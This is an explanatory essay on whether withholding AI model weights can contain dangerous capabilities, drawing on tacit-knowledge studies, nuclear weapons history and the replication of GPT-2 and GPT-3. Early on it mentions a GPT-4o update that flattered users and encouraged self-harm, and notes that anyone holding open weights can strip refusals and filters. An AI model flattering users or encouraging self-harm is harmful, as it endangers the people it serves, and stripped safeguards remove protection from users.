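# Can withholding model weights contain dangerous AI capabilities?

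## What is withheld when a developer withholds a model

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) keep a model private because they judge that it could help people do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems or designing weapons. They withhold the file containing the model's weights in order to contain a capability, which means keeping it from people who should not have it. Keeping the file secret is only part of containment, because others may reach the same capability without the file, by training their own model on the private model's answers or by building an equally capable model from scratch.

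### Weights, services and releases

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the model produces nonsense. During training, a program feeds the model text or other data, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the output is useful. To run the finished model, a computer converts a user's words into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of calculations, and converts the result back into words. Anyone with the file of weights and suitable hardware can do this without the people who trained the model.

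The weights file for a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time) is probably several terabytes, according to Toner's (2026) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Copying that much data out of a company unnoticed is difficult but possible. A thief who managed it would have the model's capabilities without the research team, the months of work and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into making it, and could modify the model freely.

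Most users reach a model through the developer's service, either a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The weights stay on machines that the developer controls. A model offered this way, or not offered to outsiders at all, is a closed-weight model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, run and modify.

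The difference mostly affects what the developer can do afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer offering a model as a service can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, and patch or withdraw the model. When outside evaluators found in 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the earlier version. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Anyone who has a copy can switch off the filters around it, retrain it to remove its refusals, and pass it on.

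A developer can release a model partially. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* points out that a developer can publish the code that runs a model and keep the weights, or publish the weights with little documentation or under a restrictive licence.

### The file, the outputs and the know-how

A developer can withhold three things: the weight file, access to the model's outputs, and knowledge of how it trained the model. A company that sells access to a model as a service withholds the file but provides outputs, while a company that uses a model only internally withholds both. A company that publishes the file also gives up control of the outputs, since anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can produce them. It may still keep its training methods secret.

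Outputs matter because they can be used for distillation, which is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Toner stresses that distillation is only part of a longer training process and cannot copy an entire model, so someone who distils must still do some of the development themselves.

Toner groups much of the knowledge behind a model under the heading of algorithmic secrets, which includes the model's design, the sequence of training steps, practical know-how and untried research ideas. Such a secret may be no longer than a sentence, and researchers often take these secrets with them when they change companies. This description combines two kinds of protection. A one-sentence trick is safe only while nobody repeats it, whereas practical know-how may be hard to pass on even when its owner is willing. Much of the argument about containment depends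 on how much of the second kind there is.

### Knowledge that does not fit in a document

The standard terms are explicit and tacit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) takes the definitions from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can store, copy and send it in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People acquire it through practice or from someone who already has it, usually in person.

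Developers may need a great deal of tacit knowledge to produce a weight file, but the file itself is entirely explicit, a string of numbers that a machine can copy without anyone understanding them. The need for tacit knowledge can therefore slow someone who wants to build a model, but it does almost nothing to slow someone who has a copy.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. He wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, and even with a mistaken theory of it. Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but they can't use the list until they have learned to apply it to patients. Polanyi's explanation is that a skilled person relies on many small details while attending to something else. For example, a batsman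 misses the stroke if he looks at the bat instead of the ball.

Polanyi argues that people can teach skills they cannot fully put into words. He says a teacher's instructions always leave a gap, which the pupil has to close by his own effort, and that a pupil who does so discovers something the teacher was unable to say. Close study of a skill can narrow the gap. Film of a swimmer, for example, will show some of the movements that keep her afloat, but a learner must still discover how to combine them.

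The sociologist Harry Collins found a good case for testing how much this matters beyond swimming. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Earlier designs had reached about half that pressure at most. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, first ran a TEA laser early in 1968. The design stayed classified for two years before Origin announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

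By the summer of 1971, eighteen months after the first news, Collins had located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to build one. He interviewed the people at each of them, and later those at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Nobody had succeeded by working from written sources alone, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned through visits and telephone calls to a laboratory that already had a working laser, or by an exchange of staff. Collins counted twelve such transfers, four of which involved someone moving for a long stay.

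Every laboratory that successfully taught another had a working laser of its own. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device, and both failed. One British group outside the sample built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser. It did not work, they could not see why, and they gave up.

Part of the trouble was that the successful builders did not know which details mattered. One laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. For another design, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Two others built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates and the other, in America,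 with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

This is strong evidence that documents were not enough for this device, but weaker evidence for a general claim. Collins himself says that a new, experimental field was unusually well suited to his thesis. Some of the difficulty also came from rivals concealing information from each other, and one scientist admitted to telling "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". According to a footnote in the paper, the British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind Origin with the more advanced version of the laser, which suggests that a capable group working on the same problem may not need much teaching. The need for personal contact did not stop the laser from spreading, but it slowed the spread and made it depend on who knew whom.

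Tacit knowledge can also stop being tacit. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, sorts it into kinds, some much harder to make explicit than others. Some of it is tricks of the trade that people hide, or details that experts don't think to mention and novices don't think to ask about. Some has to be shown or felt, and some consists of habits whose importance nobody has noticed. The hardest to make explicit are abilities such as speaking grammatically, which people pick up by living among others who have them and which nobody can fully explain. Personal contact reveals the hidden and overlooked details, and better science explains the unnoticed habits. A skill can also become common in a field without being put into words. If someone packages the procedure in what Collins calls a "turnkey" form, the user no longer needs the skill.

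### The premises of the containment argument

The case that withholding a model contains a dangerous capability rests on four premises:

1. The developer can keep the weight file from leaking or being stolen.
2. The model's outputs do not give the capability away to those who collect them.
3. Rebuilding the capability independently is slow, because it takes scarce chips, a great deal of money and tacit knowledge that few people have.
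4. AI does not itself supply that knowledge.

The argument holds only if all the premises are true, since an outsider needs only one way in. The first premise depends on security and staff loyalty. A developer can make the second true by serving the model to nobody, but it then forgoes the model's benefits and revenue. Once the model has customers, the second premise depends on how much a student model can learn from a teacher model's answers.

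The third premise combines obstacles that work differently. Chips are physical goods, so governments can restrict their sale, and Toner notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, runs the overwhelming majority of the most advanced chip plants. Money is an obstacle for a small group but hardly one for a large state. Tacit knowledge is an obstacle only while it remains unwritten and the people who have it don't move elsewhere.

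Keeping methods secret also does not hide the fact that a capability is achievable. The inventors of the TEA laser went ahead despite written and verbal assurances that the principle could not work, but everyone after them knew that it did. A physicist who described to Collins the patience needed to get another type of laser started said, "Once you know it will go you can do it." A developer that announces a capability while withholding the model gives rivals the same knowledge, and with it a reason to persist when their early attempts fail.

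The fourth premise supports the third. Collins's failed intermediaries are a point in favour of the fourth, because a system that had learned about a craft only from documents might, like them, know the details but lack the skill. But much of the work of training a model is writing code, running it and seeing what happens, and an AI system that can do those things can learn by practice as well as from documents. The premise could therefore hold for laboratory work with living organisms and fail for AI research, or the reverse, so it needs to be tested separately in each field.

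### The fastest of three routes

Each way around the developer takes some length of time, and the capability stays exclusive only until the fastest of them succeeds. Write L for the time until the file leaks or a thief takes it, D for the time until someone reproduces the capability by distillation, and R for the time until someone reaches it by independent replication, which means through their own training effort, without the original weights or outputs. Then

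exclusive period = min(L, D, R).

Suppose a leak would take 60 months, distillation 14 and independent replication 20 (the numbers are invented for illustration). The capability would stay exclusive for 14 months, because distillation is the fastest route. If the developer doubled its security so that a leak would take 120 months, that period wouldn't change. If it blocked distillation completely, the period would grow to 20 months, a gain of six. The developer can therefore extend exclusivity only by slowing the fastest route, and only until the next fastest becomes the limit.

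In practice nobody knows these times in advance, and uncertainty shortens the expected period. For example, with the same invented averages, distillation might take either 8 or 20 months and replication either 12 or 28, with each time equally likely and the two routes independent. The four combinations give exclusive periods of 8, 8, 12 and 20 months, which average 12, two months less than the averages alone give. The period ends as soon as either route succeeds, so early success on one shortens it even if the other is delayed.

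The rule is a simplification in two respects. First, progress on one route can make another easier. A leaked training method speeds up replication, and a developer well on the way to replicating a model can use distillation to skip some of the remaining work. Second, a capability can remain contained after a second developer reaches it. If that developer also keeps its weights closed and polices its customers, containment depends on both developers. If it publishes the weights, no one can recall them. Containment depends on the decision of every additional developer, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues for this reason that controlling how AI systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

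### Delay, permanent containment and forgetting

The three-route rule gives a length of time, and whether that counts as success depends on the goal. Permanent containment would require every route to stay closed indefinitely. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that this is the wrong goal. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of capability falls once someone has reached it. A model usually becomes dangerous at a fixed level, such as when it can help a novice attack a power grid. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

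A delay can still be very useful. Toner calls the gap between a capability's first appearance and its general availability an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what is coming and can repair software, stockpile protective equipment or screen orders for dangerous materials. Toner favours limited measures to lengthen it, but concedes that if AI advances fast enough the buffer may be too short to prevent catastrophic attacks. On this view, a delay, however long, protects people after it ends only if defenders have used it to prepare.

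Forgetting is different from either because it removes a capability from everybody, whereas containment leaves it with at least the developer. MacKenzie and Spinardi call it uninvention when a technology disappears because the people with tacit knowledge of it leave no successors. Secrecy might encourage that by keeping the number of skilled people small. But an AI model can still be used without the skill needed to train it. A company whose whole research staff left might be unable to train its best model again, but it could keep running that model as long as it had the file and the machines.

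## Nuclear weapons: the argument that they could be uninvented

In a 1995 paper, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that a society could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons because explicit knowledge is probably not enough to build one. They accepted that if it were enough, the conventional view would be right, and nobody could undo the discovery of the bomb any more than the discovery of fire.

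Their argument has three premises. Building a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge. Tacit knowledge dies out if nobody practises it and passes it on. Recreating it after that is not necessarily easier than creating it the first time. If these premises hold, and design and production stop for long enough (they suggest two generations), a state that later wants the bomb will have to reinvent it, even if it has the old drawings and some surviving weapons. They take no position on whether such a halt is likely or desirable. They also don't say the loss would be permanent, since some archaeologists believe they have recovered the lost skills of Stone Age flint workers.

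Secrecy could no longer do much to contain the explicit knowledge. In 1945 the US government published a fairly detailed history of the bomb project, the Smyth Report. In 1979 the Department of Energy went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It failed, and the attempt confirmed some of the writer's guesses. The argument therefore depends mostly on its first premise. That premise also matters for containment even if nothing is ever uninvented, because a lack of tacit knowledge would slow a rival who had obtained the documents.

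### How Los Alamos outgrew its plans

The United States set up the Los Alamos laboratory in 1943 to design the first atomic bombs. Many of the physicists thought the hard part would be the industrial production of the uranium or plutonium for a bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the bomb would be easy once the material existed. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, wrote in May 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first staffing plan, written later that year, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries.

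Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute most of it to practical tasks that had looked simple in advance. The laboratory expected to get one major component from the armed forces but ended up designing most of it. It hired an entomologist and other biologists because they knew how to handle tiny samples. In 1944 the physicists found that plutonium from the new reactors did not behave like the samples they had studied. They had to abandon one of their designs, and colleagues talked Oppenheimer out of resigning. The replacement design relied on a branch of physics the team knew less well. Their work on it was too formal and mathematical until Geoffrey Taylor, an experienced British specialist, supplied the intuition they lacked.

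This shows that knowing nuclear physics was not enough, but it doesn't show that the missing knowledge was tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that it might have been explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering. They think the historical record suggests otherwise, but they hold that conclusion tentatively because historians of the project had not been asking that question. The first people to make something also have to discover things that their successors can read about.

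### What the designers said about judgement

Between 1989 and 1991, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, on unclassified matters only. The designers had some of the fastest computers in the world, and a typical program for simulating a weapon ran to between 100,000 and a million lines. If explicit knowledge could ever replace skill, it should have done so by then. Yet the designers said even the best programs left out major pieces of physics, and they considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released in a test came within 25 per cent of it.

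Designers filled the gap with judgement, by which they meant a feel for which parts of a program to trust and which small differences between weapons would matter. In the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory in California handled 150 to 200 queries a month for each weapon system about parts nicked or scratched in the factory. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but failed. "It's too dynamic," he said. Interviewees estimated that a newcomer with the right physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and that the country had between fifty and seventy good designers.

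One reason to discount some of this is that many of the designers were campaigning against a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that computers could not replace testing helped their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi reasonably reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Nor did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have gained from saying that software was sufficient.

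The interviews are good evidence about what it takes to maintain a modern superpower's arsenal, but much weaker evidence about what it takes to build a first bomb. All but the oldest interviewees had spent their careers on highly refined weapons, built close to the point where a small change can cause failure. Early designs were larger and more tolerant of error.

### States that started with someone else's plans

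For first bombs, the best evidence is what happened in other countries. If documents were enough, a state with the material and a good description of a working weapon should have been able to copy it quickly. These are the dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi give for the first five national programmes:

| Programme | Began | First test | Years | Design help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
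| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description of a US bomb, from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | Very little; the Soviet Union broke a promise to supply a prototype |

The Soviet case comes closest to a test of explicit knowledge on its own. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed diagram and description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design effort, was already working on his own design but decided that a copy would be safer. He asked for 70 people but ended up needing many times that number. By his account, the stolen papers did little to reduce the experimental work, and his scientists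 had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. The engineering gave them the most trouble, and in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer joined as Khariton's deputy to take charge of it.

Some of the repetition may have been due to caution about a document from a spy. Still, four years is a long time for a project that had Stalin's full backing and a description of the bomb's design. The Soviet Union also had to build an atomic industry before it could use Fuchs's papers, so the closest AI comparison is a leaked account of how a developer trained its model, rather than a stolen weight file.

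Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, several of them in central roles. After Congress ended the collaboration in 1946, they wrote a working manual from memory, hoping it would let Britain duplicate the American bomb "without all the laborious Los Alamos work". In 1944 British planners had expected the entire post-war atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The veterans could list the bomb's parts and explain its principle, but none of them had worked on every part, and knowing what a component should be like was not enough for them to make it. They also changed the design twice. Some of the delay was unrelated to skill, because other government departments were slow to release staff and Britain had less to spend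 on fissile material.

The US government founded Livermore in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos. Its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but few of them had ever designed a weapon. Their first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and the first left its tower standing. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an essay for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, calls this an excellent example of how hard it is to build nuclear weapons. The example is weaker than it looks, because Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos and was trying out new materials. The foreign programmes, which had less access to American experience, all seem to have succeeded at their first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that these successes count against a strong version of their thesis.

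Pakistan may have had the most direct help. US officials said that China gave it the detailed design of a weapon that China had already tested, and that Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master part of it. Dennis, citing press reports, adds that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, but that this did little to speed up the programme. If that is right, Pakistan had both the design and the material and still lacked something else it needed. But the evidence is second-hand, and outsiders know little about how the programme progressed.

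Iraq's programme tested whether a state could make up for a lack of skill by buying technology. From the mid-1970s, Iraq bought specialised equipment and software from companies in at least seven countries, and it had plenty of computing power and a fairly large technical workforce. When international inspectors dismantled the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, they found at least five weapon designs. A leading American designer judged them all primitive, though each improved on the one before, and none was final. One assessment called the lack of skilled personnel Iraq's "nuclear Achilles heel". But Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which forced the programme onto a harder route to fissile material.

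Every national programme had to produce fissile material while it worked on design, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. A poorer country building its first reactors would probably have taken longer than the United States even if weapon design needed no tacit knowledge. Accounts of what the staff did are therefore better evidence of the need for tacit knowledge than the number of years a programme took. Khariton's team and the British veterans both set out to copy a known bomb, and both ended up repeating work that others had already done.

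### The Nth Country Experiment

The best evidence against this argument comes from the Livermore laboratory, which in the spring of 1964 asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. Analysts at the time used the term "Nth country problem" for the unknown number of states that might acquire nuclear weapons after the first four. The National Security Archive (2025), which obtains and publishes declassified US documents, has compiled what remains of the record after heavy censorship.

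The physicists were to imagine that they worked for a small country that wanted a few bombs powerful enough to give it more influence in foreign affairs. They had to avoid all classified information. The committee overseeing them communicated with them only in writing, so that no one could reveal, even by raising an eyebrow, that they were on the right track. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Livermore had planned for the work to take one year. It took three, but the physicists worked part-time, so the total effort was about three person-years.

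They chose the harder of the two wartime designs, partly because it left more room for later improvement and partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. The final draft was ready in December 1966, and in April 1967 the design underwent a "hypothetical test", the term used in the record. James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, later told Dobson that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly on the scale of Hiroshima.

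Nobody built the bomb, and the design assumed that the imaginary country already had explosives plants, workshops and a test bunker. The country would also have needed a reactor and processing plants. The project's report estimated that these would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, including salaries for several hundred people. The experiment therefore left out much of the work that had required so many staff at Los Alamos. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have produced the design, Frank suggested not, and placed the three men in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had Livermore's computers for their calculations.

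Even so, the result seriously weakens the idea that designing a first bomb requires an apprenticeship with people who have done it before. Oppenheimer had guessed in 1942 that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. Three could produce a credible design once they had twenty years of published research and knew that a bomb was possible. The experiment does not show whether anyone could have turned that design into a weapon without the skills of machinists, chemists and engineers. Frank told one audience that most technical people would think it much harder to transfer understanding than to hand over blueprints.

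### What MacKenzie and Spinardi concede

MacKenzie and Spinardi heavily qualify their own thesis. They first concede that, as with the TEA laser, knowing that the task is possible helps. Before 1945, the French, German and Soviet governments doubted that a bomb was worth the expense. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union turned a modest research project into a national priority. Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade the French that a bomb was not beyond a country of their size, and China's in 1964 did the same for developing countries. The Smyth Report had also disclosed that the United States had produced two usable materials, so later programmes could save a good deal of money by concentrating on one.

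The hydrogen bomb shows the effect most clearly. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb, and for part of that time its scientists did not know whether a hydrogen bomb could work. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain five and China three. Only France, at eight, was slower than the United States. Confidence that the bomb could work was not the whole explanation, because the designers also thought this step depended less on tacit knowledge than building an atomic bomb did.

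Much of the relevant skill also exists outside weapons programmes. People who run nuclear power stations know how to handle fissile materials, and civilian and military explosives experts have other skills needed to build a weapon. South Africa's engineers became more capable through foreign cooperation on nuclear power. All these people would still be at work if the weapons laboratories were disbanded.

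MacKenzie and Spinardi's last concession concerns crude weapons. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that a small group with stolen fissile material could make a workable bomb from ordinary commercial goods. Teller dismissed the idea as a myth. Taylor later put his name to a more cautious analysis, according to which such a group would need specialists in several fields and hands-on experience with the materials. MacKenzie and Spinardi find the later account more persuasive but admit they cannot rule out the earlier one, since nobody is known to have tried it.

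After these concessions, they claim only that the need for tacit knowledge slows a programme down, perhaps for long enough that inspectors would notice an attempt to rebuild an arsenal. Keeping the bomb uninvented would also require that fissile material be controlled and that governments no longer want the weapon. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) develops this idea, describing disarmament as the "unmaking" of an entire system of materials, skills and institutions, in which the erosion of tacit knowledge is one element among several. This proposal is more credible than waiting for everyone to forget, but forgetting plays only a small part in it.

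Dennis reaches a similar position from the perspective of intelligence work. He calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" because it makes a programme fail more often, cost more and take longer, but doesn't stop it. Governments can use the delay for diplomacy or sanctions. He doubts that anyone can buy a bomb programme as a kit. Libya seems to have tried to buy one from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but somebody in Libya would still have needed the skill to use it. A state can, however, hire people with that skill. Dennis cites reports that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers one specialised technique. He also accepts that a determined state with time, money and a civilian nuclear programme is difficult to stop, and gives North Korea as the example.

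He also gives a good example of what Collins called a turnkey procedure. In the early years of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Laboratories now buy a machine that does it. Nobody has packaged nuclear weapons this way, partly because they have no legitimate market.

### Keeping skill alive without tests

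The premise that tacit knowledge is lost when practice stops is easier to examine, because the weapons laboratories have twice had to stop nuclear testing, their main form of practice. In 1958 the United States voluntarily stopped testing for three years. Staff who lived through it told MacKenzie and Spinardi that some of the senior people left and that the younger ones came to believe their calculations completely. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons, which cast doubt on many of those in the stockpile.

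The United States stopped testing again in 1992, this time indefinitely. Before then, designers competed fiercely for a place on the test schedule, according to the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, whose Livermore fieldwork informs MacKenzie and Spinardi's account. One designer told Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty was tested, and that he had seen men in tears at the reaction to theirs. Younger designers took their simulations to veterans of many tests, who decided whether to believe them. The laboratories could continue the simulations and reviews after 1992, but each year fewer of the reviewers had seen a prediction fail in a test.

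In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 of its leading current and retired staff to discuss the future. One of them feared that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, especially their own. The group also discussed whether, without tests, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons, and the record shows no disagreement. Since 1996 the laboratories have mostly refurbished old weapons, which has given their staff practice and also revealed what they had forgotten.

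### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead that the US Navy carries on submarines. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the government lost the ability to make it. The government had produced Fogbank in the 1980s. By 2000, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons complex, set out to refurbish the W76, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. The production plant had closed in the 1990s, and all but a small pilot facility had been demolished.

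The NNSA planned to open a new plant by March 2005, which would allow two years to relearn the process, and to practise in the pilot facility in the meantime. It also considered a substitute material that would be cheaper and easier to make, but dropped the idea because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The new plant opened about a year late. Work at the pilot facility stopped in 2003 for lack of money and resumed only in 2004, on a smaller scale than planned. In March 2007 the NNSA discovered faults in its final batches and launched an emergency effort called Code Blue, which did not get the project back on schedule. The NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late.

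GAO put the cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant in Texas on standby, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills.

One journalist took the Fogbank delay as proof that expertise was being lost as Cold War scientists retired. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected that the audit described terrible management and did not show a lack of technical expertise. The auditors do blame management for the delay, but they also say that the NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank. The lost knowledge created the risk of a delay, and bad management then caused the NNSA to miss its deadline.

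Fogbank is mixed evidence for uninvention. It shows that an organisation can forget how to make something within about twenty years, even something it regards as essential. But the NNSA recovered the ability to make it, for a small sum compared with the $2.1 billion it spent on refurbishment between 2003 and 2008. It had money, a pilot plant, some records and a customer who wanted the original material. A state starting again after two generations would have much less to work with. The problem also keeps returning, and GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2020) lists the revival of dormant production capabilities among the risks to a later warhead, the W80-4.

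### The separate barrier of materials

All this concerns skill, but for most of the nuclear age governments relied on the difficulty of producing fissile material to limit the spread of weapons. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call this the most difficult step in building a bomb. During the Second World War it was a far larger undertaking than the work at Los Alamos. The workforce building the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, peaked at 45,000. Factories on that scale are hard to hide and expensive to copy, so export controls and inspections concentrated on them.

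R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, thinks that this barrier has largely gone. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he studied the history of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, in twenty countries. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) reproduces his comparison of centrifuge plants with the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which employed some 12,000 people at its peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, according to Kemp, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. In 2014 such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million.

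Kemp concludes that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could cover. According to MIT News's summary of the finding, today's policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes. If he is right, the skill needed for enrichment was never as scarce as governments assumed. Some evidence counts against this. Iraq spent heavily on uranium enrichment, although mostly by an older method, and never reached the necessary scale. In the best-known chain of centrifuge programmes, the technology passed from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea, which suggests that many states would rather acquire it than develop it themselves.

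Kemp's argument also changes how we might explain the small number of nuclear states. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 of them by the 1970s. More than thirty years later MacKenzie and Spinardi counted nine that had the bomb or had once had it. If nearly every state could have enriched its own uranium, many of them must have decided not to build a bomb, rather than been stopped by secrecy or scarce skills. Kemp therefore wants policy to focus again on why governments seek one.

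The nuclear case supports a fairly modest claim about containment. States with a description of a working bomb, and even states with people who had helped to build one, still needed years of practice of their own. Those years don't show how long secrecy about the design alone would have lasted, because the same states were also building reactors and enrichment plants, and because every earlier success had shown them that the effort would be worthwhile. MacKenzie and Spinardi saw the importance of having to produce the material in 1995, when controls on fissile material in the former Soviet Union appeared to be failing. A buyer who could get it ready-made would need only the knowledge, and no well-documented case yet shows how long acquiring that would take.

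## GPT-2, GPT-3 and o1: how long independent replication took

Bomb programmes had to produce their own fissile material, but AI developers can buy or rent their chips. Between 2019 and 2024, OpenAI announced GPT-2, GPT-3 and o1, each ahead of anything its rivals had shown, and withheld their weights. Other groups then set out to match them. None of the three models is near the frontier today.

### GPT-2

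GPT-2 continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version, which has 1.5 billion weights, saying people might use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam. It released a version with 124 million weights immediately, followed by larger ones in May (355 million) and August (774 million), and the full model on 5 November. OpenAI staggered the releases to give researchers time to look for misuse, and by November it had seen no strong evidence of any.

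OpenAI also withheld its training code and data. But its paper described the model's design, which differed only modestly from one the company had already published, and explained that the data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a model of the same size, using computing time that Google gave researchers for free. He had planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. His model was much weaker than the original, even though he had followed the paper's description.

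Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, did better. On 22 August they published the 1.5 billion weights of their own model, which did roughly as well as GPT-2 on standard tests. They had adapted another research group's public code and rebuilt the dataset from OpenAI's description. The computing would have cost about $50,000, but they too had free credits from Google. They argued that publishing was reasonable because others could build such a model too. OpenAI said the same month that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

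OpenAI's exclusive period therefore lasted six months at most, and for the last eleven weeks of the staged release anyone could download an equivalent of the model it was still withholding. Leahy's restraint delayed a public copy only until someone else chose to release one. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026) says OpenAI's approach had "elements of a publicity stunt". Whatever the motive, any capable student could tell from the publicity that the result was worth copying.

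### GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The model has 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It could translate, answer questions or write simple code after seeing a few examples of the task. OpenAI sold access through an API and never released the weights, giving both commercial and safety reasons.

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies Ben Cottier wrote for Rethink Priorities in 2022, traces how other developers caught up with GPT-3. Cottier counts a model as a replication only if it has the same architecture as the original and scores within 2 per cent of it on the same tests. The first successful deliberate attempt was Meta's OPT-175B, published in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper.

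DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, had a better model much earlier. It produced Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the paper, but published nothing about it for another year, so hardly anyone outside DeepMind could have known that OpenAI had lost its lead. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published nine months sooner, and thinks it waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Naver in South Korea and AI21 Labs in Israel announced models of similar size during 2021, also without releasing the weights.

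Matching GPT-3 had become much cheaper by the time Meta did it. These are Cottier's estimates, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| Computing cost including trials and failures | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

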